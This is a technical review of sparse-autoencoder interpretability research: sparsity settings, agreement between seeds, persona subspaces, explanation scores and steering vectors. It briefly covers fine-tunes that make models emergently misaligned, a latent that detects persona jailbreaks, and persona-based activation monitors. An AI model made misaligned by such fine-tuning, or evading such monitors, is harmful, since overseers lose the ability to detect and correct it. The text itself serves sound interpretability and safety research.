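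A sparsity penalty could also make a latent track a surface cue instead of a persona. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes this argument about reasoning, which varies more than the words that reliably accompany it, such as "wait". With an L1 penalty of 0.4, each latent loses 0.2 of its strength. A cue with strength 1 on a single latent keeps 0.8, but a behaviour of the same length spread evenly over 25 perpendicular latents has only 0.2 on each, and the penalty reduces all of them to zero. Similarly, a "toxic persona" latent could track a few hostile words. The argument uses an idealised model, and it doesn't apply if the persona has one consistent direction of its own.

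### Estimating the right L0

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose an indirect test, the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

If the same trait mixes into two otherwise perpendicular latents, with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their similarity rises from 0 to $|\gamma_i\gamma_j|$. Mixing should therefore raise the average similarity between latents, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In the synthetic test, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct L0.

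They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents performed best near the same L0. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the lowest point of the curve can be broad, so the test is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma-2-2B latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The earlier spelling study is another reason for caution, because its letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, but the best L0 evidently depends on what the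 latents are used for.

The test also gives little information about any particular persona. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a few badly mixed persona latents would hardly change the average. The theory assumes that features are perpendicular, but the model's directions for different kinds of sarcasm may overlap.

Even so, the SAEs in the main persona studies could be too sparse. Wang and colleagues, Arditi and Chen, and Vetter and colleagues used SAEs with between 50 and about 100 active latents (L0). Larger dictionaries probably need a higher L0, since the best value in the synthetic test was 7.6 for a dictionary of 25 latents and 11 for one of 50. The right L0 for GPT-4o is unknown, but 64 could be low for a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

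If it is, the toxic persona latent could contain parts of other traits, as the hedged latents of a small dictionary do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures explain some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, because the subtracted feature may not match any concept the model has learned.

### How sparsity affects agreement between seeds

Raising L0 should reduce mixing and absorption, but in TopK SAEs it also reduces agreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this drop on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents throughout and their main experiment's thresholds for stable and unstable latents.

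They also compared several activation functions. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets values below it to zero. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

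| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
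| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that training involves fewer arbitrary choices when fewer latents can be active on each token. The first few latents have to capture the token's largest components, but what remains can be divided among later latents in many ways. Similarly, in the uniqueness theorems, a dictionary's codes are easier to determine when $k$ is small.

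The trade-off between stability and accuracy isn't inevitable, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80, but had about a third as many unstable latents. The share of its latents that were unstable also didn't rise steadily with the number of active latents. The L1 SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than most of the others, but that can't fully explain their stability. With 91 active latents, the L1 SAE explained almost as much variance as TopK with 32, but only 0.6% of its latents were unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK.

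Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia-160M, where two TopK SAEs shared fewer latents as $k$ increased. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. In Song and colleagues' tests, however, L1 SAEs were among the least consistent, so the ranking may depend on how each team trains its SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose also used their sweeps to test whether absorption causes the disagreement between seeds. Absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, but agreement improved with both. Only dictionary size fitted the explanation, because larger dictionaries had more absorption and less agreement. They concluded that absorption is not the main cause. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available metric may not suit the feedforward layers they studied.

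L1 SAEs are stable, but the L1 penalty can make them less accurate for monitoring. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the penalty reduced activation strengths by roughly 25% with about 22 latents active. A persona latent could therefore recur in every run and still give readings that are systematically too low.

### Reproducible but wrong latents

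In the sarcasm example, a tighter limit can improve agreement by excluding the right answer. Suppose the model uses $p$ and $c$ as separate variables, and a researcher trains a TopK SAE with two latents on these activations.

With $k = 2$, many dictionaries fit the activations exactly, as in the earlier villain example. Different seeds may therefore return different dictionaries, and some might be correct. The activations lie along two lines, in the directions $p$ and $p+c$, so with $k = 1$ each line needs its own latent, and the absorbed dictionary is the only exact solution. Every run that reaches the optimum will return that dictionary, so these runs will agree perfectly across seeds, but none will find the direction $c$.

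An L1 penalty can have this effect without a fixed limit, because it pushes every run toward absorption. The high stability of the L1 SAEs on GPT-2 is therefore compatible with widespread absorption, though Gerasimov and colleagues did not measure absorption in them.

Varying L0 provides a partial check. A researcher could train SAEs with about 50, 100, 200 and 400 active latents on the same activations, using several seeds for each, and follow one persona latent through them. If a low L0 had mixed other traits into the latent, its direction should lose those components as L0 rises. If another latent had absorbed part of it, the persona latent should begin to fire on examples it used to miss. A latent that kept the same direction and fired on the same examples throughout would be less likely to depend on the sparsity setting.

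However, every SAE in such a sweep can still use fewer active latents through absorption, so a constant result would not rule absorption out. Ruling it out requires a comparison from outside the SAE. For sarcasm, a researcher could train a linear probe on labelled text, list the tokens where the probe detects sarcasm but the sarcasm latent is inactive, and ablate the latents that are active there. If removing the sarcasm component from one of those latents eliminated that latent's effect on the model's answers, the latent would have absorbed part of the persona.

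## Testing for a shared subspace when single features do not recur

The usual test for recurrence compares a latent with one latent at a time in another dictionary. If several latents in a retrained SAE together cover the region that one latent covered before, the test counts the old latent as missing. Comparing the spans of groups of latents can reveal the shared region. The evidence that such regions recur comes from latents in general. Researchers have measured the geometry of personas separately, mostly without SAEs, so it is an inference that persona regions also recur across SAEs.

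### Two SAEs and one plane

Suppose every activation for a mocking character lies in one plane, within 15 degrees of a central line. One SAE learns two latents in the plane, 15 degrees to either side of the line. Another learns two latents in the same plane, 65 degrees to either side. Both SAEs can reconstruct each activation exactly by adding positive amounts of their two latents. But the closest latents in the two SAEs are 50 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.64, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher using that threshold would conclude that neither latent recurred, even though both pairs span the same plane.

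As in the earlier example where villainy and sarcasm always occurred together in varying proportions, an L1 penalty would favour the narrow pair, but a TopK SAE would favour neither. This could partly explain why L1 SAEs agreed so well in the GPT-2 seed experiments.

Principal angles measure how closely two spans agree. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses them to compare the subspaces that a Llama model relies on in different tasks. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two groups of latents. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^{\mathsf T} Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest compares the two closest directions in the subspaces, the next compares the closest directions perpendicular to those, and so on. For two subspaces with $r$ dimensions each, a convenient summary is

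$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2 .$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $r/d$. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.003 for two planes but 0.65 for two subspaces of 500 dimensions, so a high overlap between large groups can be due to chance.

### What the unstable latents of GPT-2 share

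Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces in the 96 GPT-2 SAEs from their seed experiment. They first estimated how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder directions, and $p_k$ is $\sigma_k$ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank equals $m$ when $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it falls towards 1 as one value becomes much larger than the others. In samples of equal size, it was about 500 of the 768 dimensions (65%) for unstable latents and about 620 (81%) for stable ones.

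The team then tested whether the subspace carries over to other seeds. They extracted the $r$ directions that best summarise one SAE's unstable latents, then measured how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable latents lay within the span of those directions. The share was close to what the second SAE's own best $r$ directions captured, at every $r$ they plotted.

That result alone is limited evidence of a shared subspace, because any subspace of 500 dimensions captures about 65% of a random direction. In a more informative test, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions. It did almost as well when applied to other SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score around 0.2 or less. The unstable latents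 therefore occupy a recognisable part of the space in every run.

To show how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. They summed eight features to make each activation, then trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents learned for the plane still spanned subspaces that were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

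The SAEs' latents must have bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane, rather than scattered around it. A random direction in the plane has about a 25% chance of being close enough to a given one to count as a match, so twenty scattered latents would almost always include a match.

The data still contained enough information to identify the 20 features. The team selected activations on which only one unstable latent fired and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. The remaining vectors clustered around the true features, and the cluster centres matched those features much better than the SAE's latents did. This worked partly because the team knew how many features to look for. The result suggests that a latent can fail to recur because of a failure of the SAE, not a lack of information in the data.

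Gerasimov and colleagues caution that these results do not show that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The link to personas is even weaker, because most of the unstable latents they described respond to fragments of spelling, and a region of 500 dimensions is far too broad to identify a character. An unstable persona latent might belong to a much smaller shared subspace, or to none.

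### Latents that rebuild one dominant direction

In one documented case, the shared subspace has only one dimension. A few activations in a language model can be extremely large, and most of the variance then lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

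A TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 from one latent or from several that each point partly along it. For example, if PC1 is $(1,0,0)$, the latents $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ add up to a multiple of PC1 because their components perpendicular to it cancel. The same is true of $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. Both pairs can rebuild PC1, but each latent in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either latent in the other.

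Each model had 38 to 106 such latents, about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Ablating one is very damaging because the sideways parts no longer cancel, so these latents dominated rankings by ablation effect. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four of the models, removing only the sideways part caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

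This matters for persona searches that rank latents by their effect on the model. One of the worst-affected models was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose chat version Arditi and Chen searched for persona latents. Delisle and Tan did not study personas, and Arditi and Chen ranked latents by their alignment with a change in activations, so Arditi and Chen's list may not contain any of these latents. But the check is easy to run on an existing SAE. Excluding latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01 raised the share of recurring latents in the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

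### Features with more than one dimension

A single feature may need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. A circle of the days of the week is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other.

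Two latents could span the plane of such a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point on it, so sparsity favours using more latents that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions and inspected what each group reconstructed. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

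Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved sets more generally. A manifold, in their loose sense, is a curved set of few dimensions on which activations for one concept seem to lie. They describe three ways an SAE can represent one:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the set and fires on all of it.
- In shattering, each latent covers a separate part.
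- In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

SAEs of five types were trained on Llama-3.1-8B and examined on concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added, even when they far outnumbered the dimensions each concept occupied, which indicates dilution. For years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, and others tracked the decade.

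Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries may disagree between runs because many groups of latents can cover the same curved set equally well. They tested for shared structure by comparing their SAEs in three ways. Decoder directions agreed weakly, codes on random text agreed only slightly better, and codes for activations from a single manifold agreed strongly.

The last result is weaker evidence than it appears. As the paper notes, an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve most of their geometry, so two accurate SAEs should arrange the same points similarly. The SAEs also differed in design, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the seed. The result shows that SAEs with different latents can still preserve similar geometry, but it does not show that this geometry is one of the model's own variables.

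Smooth curves can also mislead, because researchers usually draw them through the average activation for each value of a concept, and the model may never use the points in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. As they steered around the circle at an early layer, the model's later activations and output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. In ordinary text, activations clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps.

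If the weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with one latent per day describes them well, and its latents are not fragments of a larger object. The same could be true of a group of sarcasm latents. Finding that they lie in a plane or on a curve would not by itself show that the model represents the characters in between.

### Whether personas form a line, a subspace or a curved set

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), gives the broadest map of personas. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and found the main directions along which the averages differed. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions explained 70% of the variance among roles.

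The first of these directions separates roles close to the usual assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, from fantastical or theatrical ones, such as bard and ghost. Roles had similar positions along it in every model, with a correlation above 0.92 for each pair. The second direction matched well between Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, but not between either of them and Gemma. The third matched only partly between Qwen and Llama, at 0.56, and hardly at all with Gemma.

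One persona direction, from assistant-like to theatrical, appears in all three models. The others are less certain, and individual principal components, like SAE features, may not recur. When two components explain nearly equal variance, a small change in the list of roles can rotate them within their shared plane. This could explain some of the disagreement about the third direction. If so, the spans of the first five or ten components would agree more than the individual components do.

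Four to 19 dimensions is also very few compared with the 131,072 latents in an SAE. If personas vary mainly within such a small space, dozens of persona latents must either overlap heavily there or get much of their direction from something else, such as topic or style. Lu and colleagues found that the persona directions explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, and they expect the rest to reflect content and syntax.

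Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved set. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the activations over 40 questions per persona. Estimates of the set's dimension ranged from 15 to 23. They then tested how well several measures of distance between personas predicted which of two personas would behave more like a third, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

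| Distance between personas | Correct in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, rescaled by how much personas vary in each direction | 64.3% |
| Shortest path through neighbouring personas | 65.8% |
| Shortest path, with local rescaling | 68.2% |

More than a third of the improvement comes from rescaling alone, which does not require curvature. The rest suggests that paths through existing personas predict behaviour better than straight lines, but this would also be true if the personas formed separate clusters. The steering results are ambiguous in the same way. For the pairs where the two routes differed most, responses had a coherence score of 0.72 along the smoothed path and 0.58 along a straight line. The unsmoothed path scored 0.67, so much of the benefit may come from staying near real personas. Each persona was also represented by a single average, which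 hides how much one character varies between conversations.

On this evidence, a direction reasonably describes how assistant-like a model is being, and a subspace of perhaps 5 to 25 dimensions better describes the range of characters. The case for curvature is plausible but modest. An experiment like the one on weekdays could strengthen it, for example with prompts for slightly, moderately and extremely sarcastic advisers. If their activations filled the path between the extremes and the model's answers changed gradually along it, sarcasm would be a continuous quantity. If the activations clustered at a few points, separate latents would better describe the different manners.

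### Persona subspaces and different fine-tunes

Researchers studying emergent misalignment can also fine-tune the same model on different kinds of bad advice and check whether its activations change in the same way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activation changes had a similarity of 0.90 after Nadaf removed what they shared for generic reasons. Matched random changes to the weights gave 0.11, while chance alone would give 0.014, so using chance as the baseline would have made the agreement look stronger than it was.

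Nadaf also extracted persona subspaces from the model before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, the four main directions of difference formed a subspace. A similar procedure using other contrasts, such as formal and casual language, gave subspaces for style.

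| Subspaces compared | Overlap | Expected for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, between domains | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style, between domains | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Shared persona subspace and shared style subspace | 0.182 | 0.0016 |

The persona subspaces overlap over 600 times as much as random ones, but the style subspaces overlap even more. Overlap above the random level therefore shows that a subspace is shared, but not that it represents a persona. The low overlap in the last row is better evidence that the persona subspace is distinct, although it still contains some style. Nadaf chose four dimensions in advance, so the result does not show that a reckless persona needs four. All the measurements come from one model.

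The misalignment subspace also overlaps with the assistant direction that Lu and colleagues described (average cosine similarity 0.565). So becoming misaligned seems to involve both moving away from the assistant and something more specific.

Two further studies support the idea of shared structure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the main directions of change in models trained on insecure code and on toxic text. The first direction in the toxic-text model closely matched the second in the insecure-code model. Comparing only the first directions would have missed this match. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found attention heads at the same locations in different fine-tunes, and the heads' activations could partly replace one another.

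*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. A subspace shared by several fine-tunes could likewise reflect a property of their training texts unrelated to character, which is a reason to include fine-tunes on harmless data of the same length and format.

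### A procedure for persona latents

None of these studies tested whether persona latents from several SAEs span a common subspace. Researchers could do so with methods that already exist:

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and identical settings.
2. Run the same persona search on each SAE, with the same prompts and ranking rule, and keep the same number of latents, such as ten. Exclude latents that mainly rebuild PC1.
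3. For each pair of SAEs, match the latents one to one and set aside the pairs that recur individually.
4. Compute the overlap between the spans of the remaining latents.
5. Repeat the comparison with randomly chosen latents, and with latents that the same search selects for an unrelated property, such as formal language.

The third step prevents a few stable latents from producing the whole result. If six of ten perpendicular latents recurred exactly and the other four pointed in unrelated directions, the overlap would be 0.6, all of it from the six stable latents.

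Random latents are a better baseline than random directions because a trained dictionary does not fill the space evenly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a similar baseline when comparing the spans of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. These spans fell into clear groups of layers, while the spans of 100 randomly chosen rarer latents were nearly perpendicular. For personas, the random latents should also fire about as often as the persona latents. The comparison with formal language is stricter because it would show how much agreement the search itself produces.

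The same approach can examine one missing latent. Let $d$ be its decoder direction, of length 1, and $Q_B$ a basis for the persona latents found in another SAE. The share of the latent that lies in their span is

$$s = \lVert Q_B^{\mathsf T} d \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a "sarcastic villain" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of two perpendicular latents, "sarcastic" and "villain", in the second SAE. Neither counts as a match, but the plane they span contains $0.36 + 0.36 = 72\%$ of its squared length. The span of ten random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions would contain about 0.2%. The group of latents used for the comparison has to be small and fixed in advance, because the full dictionary normally spans the whole space and would contain any direction.

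Overlap may be low because each search found only some of the latents that cover a persona, especially if an SAE divides it among many. Searching for similar decoder directions may miss the rest, since latents that cover different parts of a curved set can be almost perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents more successfully by how often they fire together or exclude one another, adjusting for how often each fires overall. Adding latents related in this way to each persona group and repeating the comparison would show whether the first search was too narrow.

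If the unstable persona latents overlap much more than both controls, the subspace is a better candidate for real structure than any latent in it, and the labels on individual latents depend on the run. A monitor could then measure the length of an activation's projection onto the subspace, which doesn't depend on how an SAE divides it. That measure would also respond to harmless characters in the same subspace, so it would need testing on both harmful and harmless characters. Editing would still require choosing a direction within the subspace, and different steering vectors can have the same effect.

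## What explanations, steering and ablation can establish

Comparing dictionaries can show whether a persona latent recurs, but not whether its label is right or whether the model uses its direction. To investigate those questions, researchers read or score explanations of the latent, steer the model with it, or ablate it. Of the experiments below, only Wang and colleagues' steering of GPT-4o tested persona latents. The others studied latents in general, steering vectors found without an SAE, or image models, so applying their results to persona latents is an inference.

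### Explanations of random networks

An explanation score measures how well a short description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. One language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes the description. Another uses the description to guess where the latent fires in new passages. The decoder direction, which steering uses, has no effect on the score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must have learned anything for its SAE features to get good automated interpretability scores. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed trained models a new random vector for every token, so repeated words got unrelated vectors.

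In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random copies did worse. One latent from an untrained model fired on the word "papers", and its explanation correctly mentioned academic papers and court documents.

A random network can produce such latents because each word still enters it in a consistent way. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

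$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse code $z$ and a new set of directions, $WD$. An SAE could then recover structure that comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause. Another is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were.

The entropy of each latent's activation across the vocabulary did separate trained from random models. This entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but because of this difference they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

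Gerasimov and colleagues also found that explanation scores could be high in their GPT-2 with random weights, even though few of its latents recurred across seeds. A good explanation therefore can't replace retraining the SAE to check whether a latent recurs.

### Explanations when the SAE itself is partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. A second let each decoder direction change, but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at or above 0.8. A third froze the encoder directions instead, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

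On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, had a mean explanation score of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. The SAE with restricted decoder directions scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The 0.88 score doesn't show that random latents are as easy to explain as trained ones, because this SAE could still learn a great deal. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 limit, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. The encoder, on which the explanation score depends, was also free to learn. Scores fell in the stricter test, which froze the encoder.

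### How much a good explanation says about one latent

Within a trained model, a good explanation is only weak evidence that a latent will recur in SAEs trained with other seeds. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations for all the latents in two SAEs for Pythia-160M. Latents found with more seeds had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, although the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else.

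Gerasimov and colleagues' counts suggest that a score above 0.7 is only weak evidence that a latent is stable. About 1,020 of their unstable latents and 6,550 of their stable ones scored above 0.7. If they scored every latent in the SAE, that is about 64% of the unstable latents and 77% of the stable ones, so a score above 0.7 raises the odds that a latent is stable by a factor of only about 1.2. A perfect score raises them by a factor of about 4.5, though each score was based on just 14 passages.

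The content of an explanation is a better indicator of a latent's stability than the explanation's score. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the explanations of stable latents and 4% of those of unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11% of the stable group and 39% of the unstable group. Given only the text of 100 explanations, half from each group, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of the latents as stable or unstable.

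By this standard, the persona latents in GPT-4o look better than most. Wang and colleagues compare many of their ten latents to "context" features, which respond to a property shared by a long stretch of text. The tokens that activate these latents have no obvious connection to the concept, whereas latents in random networks typically respond to a single word.

But a random transformer also mixes earlier tokens into each activation, so one of its latents might respond to a passage full of hostile words. In the jailbreak test, latent #10 separated persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. To check whether a response to words could explain this score, researchers could train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, choose its best latent on one set of jailbreaks, and score it on another. If that latent did nearly as well, the 0.93 would be evidence of a difference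 in vocabulary rather than of a persona the model had learned.

### Why different vectors can steer a model in the same way

Steering tests the direction itself, unlike an explanation score. But a successful steering test might not show that the direction is unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors would have the same effect.

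Let $h$ be an activation and $o(h)$ the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding the vector $v$ changes the logits by approximately

$$o(h + \alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each entry of $h$. The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $n$ for which $Jn = 0$. Adding any of these to $v$ has no effect, since $J(v+n) = Jv$. If activations had two entries and only the first affected the logits, $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ would steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2.

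The argument is correct, but the ambiguity may be small. The Jacobian differs between prompts, and a vector leaves the logits unchanged on every prompt only if it lies in the null space of every Jacobian. If one prompt's null space contains only changes to the first entry of the activation and another's contains only changes to the second, no nonzero vector is in both. A vocabulary also has far more entries than an activation, so the null space of $J$ could contain only the zero vector even for a single prompt.

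Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts, not the null space of $J$ itself. They found only 57 to 63 substantial directions of variation out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one activation per prompt, however, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 directions in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they don't vary can also have a large effect. For example, suppose the output for an activation $(a, b)$ is $a + 5b$, and $b$ is 0 for every prompt. Then $b$ never varies, but changing it affects the output five times as much as changing $a$ by the same amount. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the null space is the same as the space of directions in which activations barely vary.

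Even where a null space exists, removing the part of a steering vector that lies in it leaves a unique shortest vector with the same effect. The ambiguity is therefore limited to added components that have no effect. It doesn't mean that two unrelated directions could both be the one the model uses for villainy.

### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a steering vector without an SAE by averaging the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector to it and used classifiers to compare how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 100 prompts.

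They measured the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 answers would differ by about 0.11 by chance alone, so the random vectors had little detectable effect on the traits.

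The test shows that steering tolerates random noise, which is to be expected even if each trait depends on a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so adding one as long as the steering vector would change the push along the trait's direction by less than 2% of the vector's length.

The added vectors were not in the null space, because they changed the logits. For Qwen, adding a random vector to the steering vector changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector alone had. For Llama, the figure was 54% to 84%. The trait classifiers did not detect these changes.

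Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise another comparison, in which adding a random vector to the steering vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry explains much of this difference. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding the perpendicular one. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, adding would therefore change the logits $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ times as much as replacing. For Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73, which can be explained without a null space.

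They also compared each steering vector with a second one, the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector changed the scores much. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because it gives only the difference between the two vectors' scores, not how far each score moved from its unsteered value.

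The most extreme pair of vectors, for sentiment in Llama, had a similarity of −0.54. If the two were equally long and differed only by a part that the model ignores, at most 23% of the squared length of either could affect the output. That explanation is possible, but it seems at least as likely that both vectors have only a weak effect.

In another test with different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores. But Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should make $d$ smaller. The paper gives a good reason not to infer a unique direction from behaviour alone, but little evidence that unrelated directions represent the same trait.

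### Why SAE directions have less freedom

Nothing in a behavioural test stops a researcher from adding an inert component to a steering vector, but an SAE's training does. Suppose a latent with strength $z$ helps to reconstruct an activation exactly. Adding $\beta n$ to its decoder direction, where $n$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the activations, raises the squared error on that token by

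$$\beta^2 z^2.$$

Training would therefore remove the addition even if the language model ignored $n$ completely. The ambiguity that remains in an SAE is the kind described in earlier sections, where traits that occur together can be split between latents in several ways.

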